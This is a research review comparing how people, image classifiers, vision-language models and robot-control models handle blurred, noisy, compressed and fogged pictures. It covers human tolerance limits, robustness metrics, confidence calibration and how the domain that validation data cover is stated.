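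Geirhos and colleagues ran 12 experiments of this kind in a laboratory, one for each type of degradation, and collected 82,880 answers. Most experiments had five or six observers. The researchers compared the observers with three networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures: GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. People and networks did about equally well on pictures with altered or missing colour. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better under blur, rotation and uniform noise, which adds to each pixel a random number drawn evenly from a fixed range.

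As image quality fell, people still used all 16 categories about equally often, while the networks' answers were increasingly concentrated in a few. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as "bottle".

### Training on degraded pictures

The networks in that comparison had been trained on clean images, so their errors on degraded images may have come only from a lack of training on them. Two groups tested this and got opposite results.

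Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 crowd workers to identify ten breeds of dog. The workers first browsed 250 labelled pictures and then classified new ones without a time limit, spending a median of six seconds on each clean practice picture. They got 92.9% of these right on average, and the researchers removed one worker who scored 8%. On blurred and noisy pictures, people were more accurate than three networks, even after the researchers tuned the networks on the same kind of damage. People lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while networks lost it faster under noise. People's mistakes were hardly correlated with those of the networks.

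The scoring may have inflated the human lead. To keep workers from remembering a picture, Dodge and Karam showed the most degraded version first and a milder one only after a wrong answer. A right answer also counted for all milder versions. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would therefore get credit for 41% of the pictures at the mildest of the five levels (1 − 0.9⁵). The researchers scored the networks the same way, but a network that repeats a wrong answer gains nothing from extra attempts. The most degraded level avoids this problem because people and networks get only one attempt there.

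Geirhos and colleagues trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one kind of image, and these networks clearly outperformed people on the distortions they were trained on. The next table gives accuracy in percent. The blur has a standard deviation of 7 pixels, and the salt-and-pepper noise turns 20% of pixels black or white.

| Test pictures | People | Network trained on clean pictures | Trained on blur | Trained on uniform noise | Trained on salt-and-pepper noise |
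|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 88.5 | 96.7 | 86.1 | 8.1 | 10.4 |
| Blur | 49.8 | 21.1 | 92.6 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Uniform noise | 45.6 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 80.3 | 10.2 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | not tested | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 79.4 |

Two differences between the studies probably explain the conflict. Dodge and Karam used 250 training pictures, while Geirhos and colleagues used roughly 250,000, about a fifth of ImageNet. The people in the later study also saw each picture for only a fifth of a second.

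The bottom two rows of the table show that the specialists' skill was narrow. The network trained on uniform noise scored 80.3% on it but only 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, no better than guessing. Training on a wide mixture of degradations did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks this way, each without one of the two noise types, and these scored 11.0% and 13.6% on the type they had not seen. The two types look much alike to people, but the researchers had no human scores for salt-and-pepper noise, so their claim that people would do equally well on both rests on informal comparison.

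Dodge and Karam point out that people, too, have seen blurred and noisy images before. Geirhos and colleagues reply that people have never seen many of the exact manipulations used in the experiments, such as uniform noise added to greyscale images at 30% of their original contrast. On this evidence, ResNet-50 can learn to handle any one of these degradations but does worse than people when the degradation is new to it.

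### Measuring visual change

Researchers need a common scale to measure how much image degradation people tolerate. A corruption's settings cannot serve as that scale, because the same setting affects different pictures differently. For example, brightening a picture makes objects easier to see if the picture is dark, but harder to see if it is already bright.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, therefore use the visual-change score. It is 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and otherwise

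visual change = 1 − VIF

VIF stands for visual information fidelity. It estimates how much information a viewer can extract from the degraded picture, as a share of what the viewer could extract from the original. The calculation splits a picture into patterns of different sizes and directions, and treats the viewer's visual system as a source of noise. Take a single pattern with variance s², and let n² be the variance of the viewer's internal noise. If a corruption multiplies the pattern's contrast by g and adds noise with variance v², then

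VIF = log(1 + g²s² / (v² + n²)) / log(1 + s² / n²)

Suppose s² is 63 times n² for one pattern, so the bottom of the fraction is log₂ 64 = 6. Blur that reduces the contrast to a third (g = 1/3) makes the top log₂ 8 = 3, and so does added noise with v² = 8n². Both corruptions therefore give this pattern a visual change of 0.5. For a whole picture, one sums the top and the bottom separately over all patterns and places.

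The score suits damage that amounts to lost contrast plus added noise in each small region, but not rotation or other geometric changes. It also counts every pattern, including those that don't help anyone recognise the object.

### The range people tolerate

Hu and colleagues propose that when a system takes over a visual task from people, image changes that do not affect people's decisions should not affect the system's either. They turn this rule into two requirements that a program can check.

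Correctness-preservation requires the network to be at least as accurate on degraded pictures as on the originals, within the range of change that people tolerate. Prediction-preservation concerns how often the network gives the same answer before and after the change, right or wrong, and its target is the rate of agreement for pictures that have hardly changed. This requirement needs no labels, so developers can check it on any collection of pictures.

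A network can meet one requirement and fail the other. Suppose it is right on 80 of 100 pictures, and adding frost makes it get ten of these wrong but ten others right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but at least 20 of its answers have changed. Cidon and colleagues found that gains and losses cancelled in this way when they saved phone photographs at different JPEG qualities. Conversely, a network that gives the same answers before and after degradation preserves its predictions perfectly, even if many of those answers are wrong.

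To measure what people tolerate, Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 crowd workers pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each picture contained a car. They used 1,000 pairs of original and degraded pictures for each of eight kinds of change, and collected five answers per picture. They then sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point where people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. For frost, accuracy dropped only beyond a visual change of 0.84, and agreement with the answers on the originals dropped only beyond 0.91. The next table gives six of the eight results for ImageNet pictures.

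| Change | Limit for correctness | Limit for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

People could still tell whether a blurred picture contained a car up to a visual change score of 0.98, an estimated loss of 98% of the visual information. With random colour changes, the limit was 0.48. These limits would be much closer together if the score measured the information that people need for this task. A visual change of 0.9 therefore does not mean that a picture is unrecognisable, and a limit for one corruption does not apply to another.

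The limits do not carry over to other kinds of pictures. For the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10, the JPEG limit fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and both frost limits fell to 0.61. Within ImageNet the results were stable, since curves from random subsets with 60% of the pictures matched those from the full data within their margins of error. Telling cars from other things is also easy, and people would probably tolerate less blur if they had to name the model of the car.

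The limits also depend on how much data the researchers collect, because a drop in accuracy must be statistically significant to count. If people are right 95% of the time on the originals, researchers with 125 answers at a given level of damage can detect only drops of about 3 percentage points or more. With 12,500 answers, they could detect a drop of 0.3 points, so the limit would be lower.

### Thirteen networks and a strict test

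Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers on the car task. None met the requirements with 95% confidence, although several came close on prediction-preservation. For the networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy within the human limits was at most about half a percentage point below accuracy on clean pictures. Under frost, for example, ResNet-50 scored 99.1%, compared with 99.6% on clean pictures. The drops on CIFAR-10 were larger, reaching 8 points for one network under contrast changes.

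Failing this test is not strong evidence of a gap between networks and people. To pass, a network's results must show with 95% confidence that its accuracy does not drop, so a network with no true drop would still fail about 95% of the time. In the worked example of ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, the difference between clean and noisy accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.61 points. With that much uncertainty, the network could pass only by scoring a full point higher on noisy pictures than on clean ones, which was impossible because it was already 99.5% accurate on clean ones. A test that allowed a small stated loss, such as half a point, would better separate good networks from bad ones.

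### Accuracy over the full range of damage

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) returned to the harder task with 16 categories. They recruited 7,718 crowd workers and tested 14 corruptions, including several kinds of noise and blur but not JPEG. The workers gave about 70,000 answers on degraded pictures and 50,000 on originals, again after seeing each one for 200 milliseconds.

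Instead of looking for one limit, the researchers measured accuracy at every level of visual change v and took the area under the curve:

robustness = ∫ a(v) dv, from v = 0 to v = 1

Here a(v) is the accuracy at visual change v. To estimate it for a network, the researchers degraded 50,000 pictures at random settings, sorted them by visual change into 40 bins, measured accuracy in each bin and fitted a smooth curve that never rises. If accuracy stays at 90% up to a visual change of 0.8 and then falls in a straight line to 10% at a visual change of 1, the area under the curve is 0.72 + 0.10 = 0.82.

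Shen and colleagues used the same 40 bins to check which levels of damage ImageNet-C contains, counting a bin as covered if it held at least 20 pictures. For the nine corruptions they compared, ImageNet-C covered between 33% and 59% of the range.

| Corruption | Share of the visual-change range that ImageNet-C covers (%) |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4 |
| Defocus blur | 53.8 |
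| Shot noise | 46.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6 |
| Frost | 43.6 |
| Impulse noise | 38.5 |
| Motion blur | 33.3 |
| Glass blur | 33.3 |

For Gaussian noise, almost all of ImageNet-C lies above a visual change of 0.5, so its scores provide very little evidence about mild noise. This gap can change which network looks better. A ResNet-50 trained only on pictures repainted in artistic styles scored higher on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise than a version also trained on ordinary photographs, but it scored lower over the full range of noise levels.

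Even with full coverage, the area gives equal weight to every level of visual change, although cameras in use produce some levels far more often than others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest other weights for particular uses, such as more weight on heavy snow for the Arctic. Their test pictures covered only 59% of the range for shot noise and 64% for impulse noise, with few examples of mild damage, and the fitted curve fills in the rest.

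### Where people lead and where networks do

Shen and colleagues compared the curves of 21 networks with the human one. Their main index is the share of human performance that a network matches:

1 − (area by which people lead) / (area under the human curve)

A network scores 1 only if it is at least as accurate as people at every level of damage. Beating people at some levels does not offset a shortfall elsewhere, so a separate index records where networks are more accurate than people.

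Under Gaussian noise, no network reached an accuracy score of 1. The three best were DINOv2-giant (a predecessor of DINOv3), a version of the vision transformer DeiT-B, and a ConvNeXt network trained on adversarial images. All three beat people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. Human accuracy falls quickly at that point, but the networks could still recognise some of the objects, so the images still contained information that people could not use in a fifth of a second.

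The gap between people and networks was largest for blur. Vision transformers generally came closest to people across the corruptions. The newest networks tested date from 2023, so the results do not show how current networks compare with people.

The results were different for consistency, which is how often the answer stays the same after degradation. The three best networks matched or exceeded people over the whole range of Gaussian noise, and every network did so under mild noise. But this comparison favours networks, because no worker saw two versions of the same picture, so human consistency measures whether different people agree. Two people who glimpse the same unchanged picture may give different answers, whereas a network with fixed weights always gives the same one.

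Training on the missing levels of damage reduced the gap in accuracy. Shen and colleagues retrained an ordinary ResNet-50 on degraded versions of about 12,000 pictures, with these results:

| Corruption | Area before | Share of human performance before (%) | Area after | Share after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 0.532 | 64 | 0.694 | 83 |
| Frost | 0.429 | 52 | 0.575 | 69 |
| Glass blur | 0.468 | 57 | 0.647 | 77 |

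These figures imply that the area under the human curve was between about 0.81 and 0.84 for all three corruptions. The retraining used the same corruptions as the test, so it does not show that the network would perform well on a new corruption.

The human data also fill the gap that Geirhos and colleagues had left. People's accuracy curves for Gaussian, uniform, shot and impulse noise were statistically indistinguishable, and impulse noise closely resembles salt-and-pepper noise. The curves for five kinds of blur formed a second group. Most networks, however, came closer to human performance under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise, but only at visual changes above about 0.8. Equal human performance on two kinds of noise therefore does not show that a network will handle both equally well.

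Shen and colleagues suggest using these groups to save effort, by measuring people on one corruption and reusing the result for others that look the same. To check whether two corruptions look the same, they show people pairs of degraded pictures and ask if the damage is of the same kind. If people do no better than guessing, the human data for one corruption can be reused for the other. The check takes about five minutes, while a full set of experiments takes more than five hours.

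### Silhouettes and textures

In September 2026, a group led by Biyu He at New York University published a much larger comparison in *iScience*, covering more than 200 networks. According to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), the group altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third kind filled the picture with many small objects, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the typical outline. No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. Networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the overall silhouette.

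The study examines which information networks can use. It does not measure how well they tolerate noise, blur or compression, because none of these alterations is of that kind. The result agrees with *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), in which Baker, Lu and colleagues tested networks on silhouettes, outlines and glass figurines. They concluded that the networks used the shape of an object's parts but not its overall shape. Burgert and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion with shuffled pictures. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) likewise reports that people rely heavily on shape, while networks tend to rely on texture.

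Networks' difficulty with overall shape could help explain why they fall so far behind people on blurred images, since heavy blur leaves little more than the rough outline. Researchers could test this by checking whether the networks that do best on silhouettes also lose the least accuracy under blur.

### Objections to human judgement as the standard

Geirhos and colleagues showed each image for only a fifth of a second to make the comparison with one-pass networks fair. This probably lowers human accuracy. In practice, an inspector who is unsure about a grainy picture can keep looking at it. Longer viewing would likely widen the gap where people lead, and might reduce or reverse it where networks lead, such as under extreme noise. The effect on Hu and colleagues' limits is harder to predict, because a short display also lowers accuracy on the original pictures.

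Geirhos and colleagues preferred a laboratory to online experiments with crowd workers, which give little control over display times, screens, viewing angles and attention. Screen size and viewing distance matter especially for blur and noise. Shen and colleagues argue that a standard for the average person needs many people, and that a large group reduces the influence of outliers. They and Hu and colleagues kept only workers who passed a qualification test and hidden checks. Careless answers that pass these checks lower the human curve, which makes networks look better. They can also hide the point at which people start to fail, which widens the range people seem to tolerate and makes the requirement for networks stricter. Despite the differences in method, the laboratory and online studies both found people well ahead of ordinary networks under blur and noise.

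An average also hides differences in skill. Dodge and Karam's workers had a training session and no time pressure, yet their accuracy on clean pictures had a standard deviation of 5.2 points. A dog breeder would presumably do better than most of them. One solution is to measure the people who would otherwise do the job. Hu and colleagues stress that their data apply to one task, one source of images and one kind of change, so a new use needs a new experiment anyway. They also argue that the experiment takes modest effort. Five thousand answers at 0.2 seconds each take 1,000 seconds of viewing, while labelling 100,000 training pictures three times, at two seconds per label, takes 600,000 seconds. The estimate leaves out the time people need to respond, and specialists cost more than crowd workers, but 5,000 answers are still far fewer than 300,000 labels.

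Hu and colleagues also consider whether the standard is too hard for networks to meet. They keep it so that the comparison between people and machines is fair. They suggest that networks might meet it after training on degraded pictures from the whole range that people tolerate, but they did not test this.

The most serious difficulty arises when the evidence lies in detail that people cannot see. Radiology is a plausible case, because a faint texture in a scan might indicate disease even if no radiologist notices it. Yin and colleagues' networks recognised objects from barely visible patterns, so such detail can be informative. Suppose radiologists judge 80% of scans correctly, and a network judges 95% correctly because it also uses the faint texture. If compression removes the texture, the radiologists still score 80%, so the change is within the range they tolerate, but the network drops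 to 85%. The network then fails the correctness requirement, even though it is still more accurate than the radiologists and the evidence it used is gone. A hospital that chose its compression setting by what radiologists tolerate would lose useful information.

Human judgement can still serve as a standard for degraded pictures that people judge correctly, and not by luck. Such a picture contains enough evidence for the right answer, so a network that gets it wrong has failed to use that evidence. This argument does not apply to pictures that people get wrong even when the pictures are clean. In the radiology example, the network should therefore still get right the scans that radiologists read correctly after compression. To measure how much compression reduces the network's accuracy on the other scans, the hospital would have to test the network at each compression setting against diagnoses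 that do not depend on anyone reading the scan, such as biopsy results.

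## How current vision and vision-language models handle degraded images

Many systems newer than the ones compared with people are vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open vision-language models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, on two sets of questions. The questions in MMBench are mostly about what a picture shows, while MMMU-Pro contains exam questions that need more reasoning.

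The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy models lost on MMBench. Each column is an average of three models. On clean pictures, the averages were 89.8% for Qwen3-VL and 87.3% for InternVL3.5.

| Change, mild / strong setting | Qwen3-VL, mild / strong | InternVL3.5, mild / strong |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 80 / 20 | 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.6 |
| Shot noise, scale 25 / 5 (lower is noisier) | 0.6 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 12.4 |
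| Zoom blur, factor 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.6 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 13.4 |
| Glass blur, σ 0.5 / 1.3 pixels | 7.0 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 7.1 |
| Pixelation, scale 0.9 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 6.1 | 0.6 / 13.0 |
| Enlargement, 1.5 / 6 times | 2.3 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 30.6 |

Heavy JPEG compression lowered scores by less than one point. Strong noise and blur lowered them more, by amounts that varied between model families. Strong shot noise, for example, lowered scores by 12.9 points for Google's Gemma 3 and 5.6 points for the Molmo2 models. Enlarging a picture caused the largest losses. Since enlargement by itself removes no information, the cause may be how the models process large pictures or how the benchmark prepares them.

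Reasoning before answering did not make models more robust. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 50.0% on clean MMMU-Pro pictures, compared with 35.2% for the ordinary version. But it lost an average of 3.8 points over all 133 degraded settings, while the ordinary version lost about 0.5. The reasoning version probably lost more because it gets more information from the picture.

### Severity as a predictor

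On average, models lose more accuracy as corruption becomes more severe. On MMBench, mild corruption removed 1.6% of the accuracy that models gain from having the picture, moderate corruption 4.0% and strong corruption 9.7%. This pattern is less reliable for individual types of corruption. Saxena and colleagues computed the rank correlation between severity and loss, which is 1 when every increase in severity increases the loss. It averaged 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro.

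Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, although the paper rules this out because the random seeds were fixed. Fixed seeds don't remove the luck in choosing the 532 MMMU-Pro questions, each worth 0.2 points. Chance is a less likely explanation for glass blur, because its mildest setting did the most damage in both families. Glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels and also smooths the picture, so the stronger smoothing at higher settings may hide the scrambled pixels.

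Severity levels can also miss the range where models fail. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, measured fog by visibility in metres. They estimated the distance z to each point in 1,000 photographs and reduced its contrast to a share

t = exp(−3.912 z / V)

where V is the visibility. At z = V, 2% of the contrast remains, which is the conventional limit for seeing a dark object. Five small models had to identify an object marked with a red box. Their accuracy fell halfway to chance at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres. ImageNet-C's five fog severities correspond to only 55 to 110 metres, and all five models stayed within 5 points of their clean accuracy there. The distances in metres depend on an unverified depth estimate, but an error in its scale would shift both ranges by the same factor.

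### Small models and frontier models

Phones and other small devices need compact models, which developers make by using fewer parameters or storing each one with less precision. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, compared SmolVLM2, with 500 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL stored at 4 bits per parameter. On 100 pictures that both models had answered correctly, Gaussian blur lowered each model's accuracy to 97%. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 0 to 7 points, so the test could not have detected a modest difference between the models.

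The same Qwen model at 16 bits scored 97% both before and after the blur, which Erol takes as a sign that lower precision increases sensitivity. But the comparison is uneven because Erol chose pictures that the 4-bit version had answered correctly, so its score could only fall, while the 16-bit version's could also rise. The blur was also milder than its nominal σ of 2 pixels suggests, because the 5×5 kernel cuts off the edges of the Gaussian and leaves an effective σ of about 1.3.

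Some larger and newer models tolerate considerable damage. In *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash transcribed clean and degraded versions of 170 diagrams. It got five diagrams exactly right from the clean version but not from a JPEG copy at quality 10, and two from the JPEG copy but not from the clean version. With a 3-pixel blur, it got two right only from the clean version and two only from the blurred one. Neither this model nor Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a significant loss from this compression or blur, although a test with 170 diagrams can miss a loss of a few percentage points.

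*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a large language model that the researchers had connected to an image encoder. The model scored about 63% on MMMU-Pro, both with clean images and with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.10 (about 25 brightness levels). Its score fell by 5.6 points at σ = 0.25 and by about 20 points at σ = 1.0. MMMU-Pro is a lenient test of vision because models can answer some of its questions from the text alone.

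Blur still harmed Gemini 3 Flash in *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026), where the model had to work out how to operate appliances from pictures, a task that depends on seeing small controls. It succeeded in 55.0% of tasks with clean pictures, 51.1% with JPEG compression at quality 20, and 38.5% with a 5-pixel blur. None of these studies includes the strongest models available in December 2026, so it is unclear how much of this weakness remains in them.

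### Tasks that depend on fine detail

Blur does less harm when the rest of the picture shows what the blur hides. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) blurred selected parts of scientific figures. The quality score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 91.6 on the originals, 88.9 when the blurred parts could be inferred from the rest of the figure, and 81.7 when they could not.

Noise and blur can make letters unreadable while the scene around them is still easy to recognise, and text is hard to infer from its surroundings. Parikh, Fein-Ashley and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, applied corruptions at the highest severity to pictures from several tests. In a text-reading test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 82.3 on clean pictures, 31.7 with noise and 19.9 with blur. On questions about everyday scenes, its score fell only from 60.2 to 51.1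 with blur.

Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, are also sensitive to image corruption. In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on simulated tasks, using corruptions from the ImageNet-C family. These are the success rates for a suite of tasks that involve handling different objects, averaged over 18 corruptions. StableVLA is the researchers' own model.

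| Model | Parameters (billions) | Clean (%) | Severity 3 (%) | Severity 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 | 69.6 | 18.2 | 2.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 | 98.4 | 82.5 | 52.8 |
| OpenPi-0.5 | 3 | 99.4 | 97.1 | 76.4 |
| VLA-Adapter | 0.5 | 96.8 | 71.0 | 29.3 |
| StableVLA | 0.5 | 98.8 | 92.4 | 70.2 |

Four of the models succeed at least 96% of the time on clean images, but at severity 5 their success rates range from 29% to 76%. Performance on clean images is therefore a poor predictor of how well a robot will perform with a poor camera image. Model size doesn't predict this either, since one of the largest models performs worst.

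A robot acts on many images in succession, and each decision is another chance to fail. If a task takes 20 decisions, each with a 97% chance of being right, and any mistake ruins the task, the robot succeeds in only 54% of attempts. Real robots can correct some mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect.

Fu and colleagues also tested a physical robot. With OpenPi-0.5, it picked up and placed objects in every clean trial, but its success rate fell by 63 percentage points under Gaussian noise and 17 under defocus blur. Smearing oil on the lens lowered the rate by 10 points, and covering the lens with plastic lowered it by 30. They ran only ten trials per setting, so one failed trial changes a result by 10 points.

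Detectors of AI-generated images rely on traces that image generators leave. Many of these traces are fine pixel patterns that JPEG compression removes or covers with its own. In *Degradation-Consistent Paired Training for Robust AI-Generated Image Detection*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) trained a small classifier on embeddings from DINOv2, whose weights they left unchanged. Its accuracy was 86.2% on clean images and averaged 64.0% across eight settings of compression, blur and shrinking. At JPEG quality 30 it was 52.3%, barely better than guessing.

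Not all detectors lose this much. B-Free, whose developers trained the encoder itself and included degraded pictures in the training data, fell only from 90.1% to an average of 82.5%. So JPEG compression that barely affects answers about a picture's content can make one detector useless while another still works.

### Training on degraded pictures

Yang and colleagues tried to make their small classifier more robust by pairing training pictures with degraded copies. They trained it to label both versions correctly and penalized differences between the two embeddings and between the two answers. Average accuracy on degraded pictures rose from 64.0% to 73.1%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 86.2% to 85.3%.

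The embedding penalty cannot have contributed to this gain, because it compares the outputs of an encoder whose weights never change, and the small classifier has no influence on it. A version with only that penalty still raised average accuracy on JPEG pictures from 54.1% to 70.7%, probably because it was trained on the degraded copies. With only the answer penalty, accuracy was 72.9%, which suggests that consistency added about two points at most.

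All eight test conditions were also used in training, so the result shows how much training helps with familiar kinds of degradation. Yang and colleagues leave unfamiliar kinds to future work. Geirhos and colleagues had already found that training on one kind of noise can fail to help with another that looks much the same to people.

### Methods that do not practise on the test corruptions

Parikh and colleagues avoided this problem by damaging the model's internal representation instead of the pictures. During training, they mixed random noise into some image tokens,

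z̃ = (1 − τ) z + τ ε

where z is the clean token, ε the noise and τ a random strength. They replaced a few other tokens with a placeholder. The model had to reconstruct the clean image features from one of its middle layers while also learning to answer questions. The next table compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without this denoising objective, using noisy pictures at the highest severity.

| Test | Standard training, clean / noisy | Loss | With denoising, clean / noisy | Loss |
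|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text (OCRBench) | 82.3 / 31.7 | 50.6 | 84.2 / 33.7 | 50.5 |
| Reading charts (ChartQA) | 83.0 / 23.4 | 59.6 | 85.4 / 26.1 | 59.3 |
| Everyday pictures (VQAv2) | 82.2 / 58.8 | 23.4 | 83.4 / 60.6 | 22.8 |
| Scenes and spatial relations (GQA) | 60.2 / 47.3 | 12.9 | 64.6 / 53.7 | 10.9 |

Denoising raised every score, but mostly by similar amounts on clean and noisy pictures, so on these tests it improved the model's general performance more than its resistance to noise. It barely reduced the drop in scores from noise on text and charts, where noise did the most harm.

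StableVLA achieves larger gains by changing the connection between the image encoder and the language model. Its adapter measures which features vary together across the patches of an image and suppresses those that vary independently, because features of an object tend to vary together, unlike random noise. A second path bypasses this filter and carries the fine detail that a robot needs to place its gripper precisely.

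Fu and colleagues trained StableVLA without noise, blur or compression, so its robustness cannot come from training on the test corruptions. Over four suites of simulated tasks at severities 3 to 5, it averaged 79.1%, compared with 58.5% for VLA-Adapter, which has the same size and training but lacks the filter. The researchers report this gain of 20.6 percentage points as a relative improvement of 35.2%. OpenPi-0.5, which also lacks the filter, averaged 76.2%, but it is six times as large and was trained on far more data.

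Repairing the features of a degraded image does not always improve a model's answers. *Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) tested a repair step and an adjustment to how the language model uses the features. Across three strengths each of noise, blur and JPEG compression, the unmodified model averaged 58.6% on questions about scenes. Repair alone gave 58.4%, adjustment alone 59.3%, and both together 59.4%.

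Methods that adapt a model during use have also had mixed results. Recomputing normalisation statistics helped ResNet-50, but a similar correction hardly helped the vision-language models that Piórczyński and colleagues tested.

### Confidence on poor pictures

A model that fails on a degraded image does less harm if its confidence also falls, because a program can then pass the image to a person. Developers can get a confidence score by prompting the model to output one, or by reading the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer. The second kind of score is often called internal confidence.

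A common measure of whether confidence matches accuracy is the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap in each,

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n the total. Erol's results for the 4-bit Qwen2.5-VL give a simple example. On 2,000 questions, the model's internal confidence was always about 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were right. All answers fall into one bin, and the error is 0.999 − 0.556 = 0.443.

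*Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus to state their confidence in their answers about pictures with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression. On 36 easy questions, average confidence exceeded accuracy at every severity. On 29 harder ones, the gap clearly widened as the damage increased. For example, GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence, but after moderate noise was added, it answered with the same confidence that there was nothing unusual.

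The models sometimes declined to answer when a picture was badly damaged. GPT-4V declined most often under defocus blur and also had the lowest calibration error there, but this pattern did not hold for noise. The question sets were small because the researchers checked every answer by hand, and all three models are now several generations old.

More recent tests with small open models also found that stated confidence is a poor warning of errors. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave Qwen2-VL-2B 100 photographs of food and four possible names for each dish. JPEG compression at quality 7 lowered the model's accuracy only from 99% to 95%, but severe darkening combined with noise lowered it to 22%, slightly below chance. Its average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 under every condition.

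A low calibration error can hide this problem. On the clean photographs, a constant confidence of 0.90 is only 0.09 away from the accuracy of 0.99, but it cannot show which answers are wrong. Ferdous therefore also measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5 on this measure, and perfect separation would give 1.

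Internal confidence scored above 0.9 in most conditions, much better than stated confidence. The evidence for mild damage is weak, however, because the model made only one mistake on the 100 clean photographs. On the darkest photographs, where the model made many mistakes, internal confidence scored only 0.62 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.75).

Fauzan and Surya found a similar failure in dense fog. At a visibility of about 2 metres, four of their five models were no more accurate than chance, but their average internal confidence was still between 0.68 and 0.84. The fog had removed nearly all contrast from most objects, so the low accuracy is understandable. The high confidence is the more serious fault because a program that relied on it would accept answers that were little more than guesses.

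Giving the models a way to decline worked better. When they were offered the option "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", they chose it more often as their accuracy fell. Abstention reached its halfway point at 1.1 to 1.6 times the visibility at which accuracy reached its own, so the models began abstaining slightly early. The wording mattered for one model, which abstained too late when the option was "I don't know".

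Ferdous did not offer the models such an option, which might have caught some of the errors on dark photographs. For systems that may receive severely underexposed pictures, he recommends checking image quality before the picture reaches the model.

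## Stating the domain that validation data cover

A program may measure noise with a standard deviation of 12 brightness levels in a new photograph. Whether it should accept the photograph depends on the pictures that developers used to test the network. Good results on pictures with noise of up to 15 levels are evidence that the network can handle this one, but results on pictures with noise of at most 3 levels are not. The check therefore needs a written description of the limits to compare new images against. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats such a description as the basis for choosing training data and for monitoring data in operation.

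### Design domain, data and model scope

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes three overlapping sets of images. Its example is a network that finds the runway in a camera image as an aircraft comes in to land.

- The operational design domain contains every image that meets the stated operating conditions. Here the runway must have standard markings and be fully visible, the weather must be clear and the time daylight, and the aircraft's position and angle must stay within fixed limits.
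- In-distribution images are those drawn from the same distribution as the training data. If the validation data also come from that distribution, as researchers usually assume, this set matches the tested domain.
- The model scope contains the images on which this particular network is right. Nobody can map it completely, because that would require the correct answer for every possible image.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides images in a similar way and gives examples for a traffic-sign detector. The next table lists them beside examples for the runway detector.

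| Region | Runway detector | Traffic-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the design domain | a runway in fog | a Chinese sign, for a car developed for Europe |
| Inside the design domain, but absent or rare in the data | a clear-day approach seen through a noisy camera | a sign that appears in only a few training images |
| Covered by the data, network wrong | an ordinary approach, with the runway marked in the wrong place | a sign the network did not learn because developers tuned training for the best overall score |
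| Covered by the data, network right | an ordinary approach, with the runway marked correctly | a common sign, named correctly |

Noise, compression and blur often put an image in the second row. The noisy approach takes place in clear daylight, at a permitted distance and angle, so it meets every stated condition. A program that checks only the aircraft's position and angle would accept it. This is why Dario and colleagues' design-domain check could not detect the noise and blur they added to test images. The network may still find the runway, because its scope can extend beyond its data, but no validation result supports relying on it to do so.

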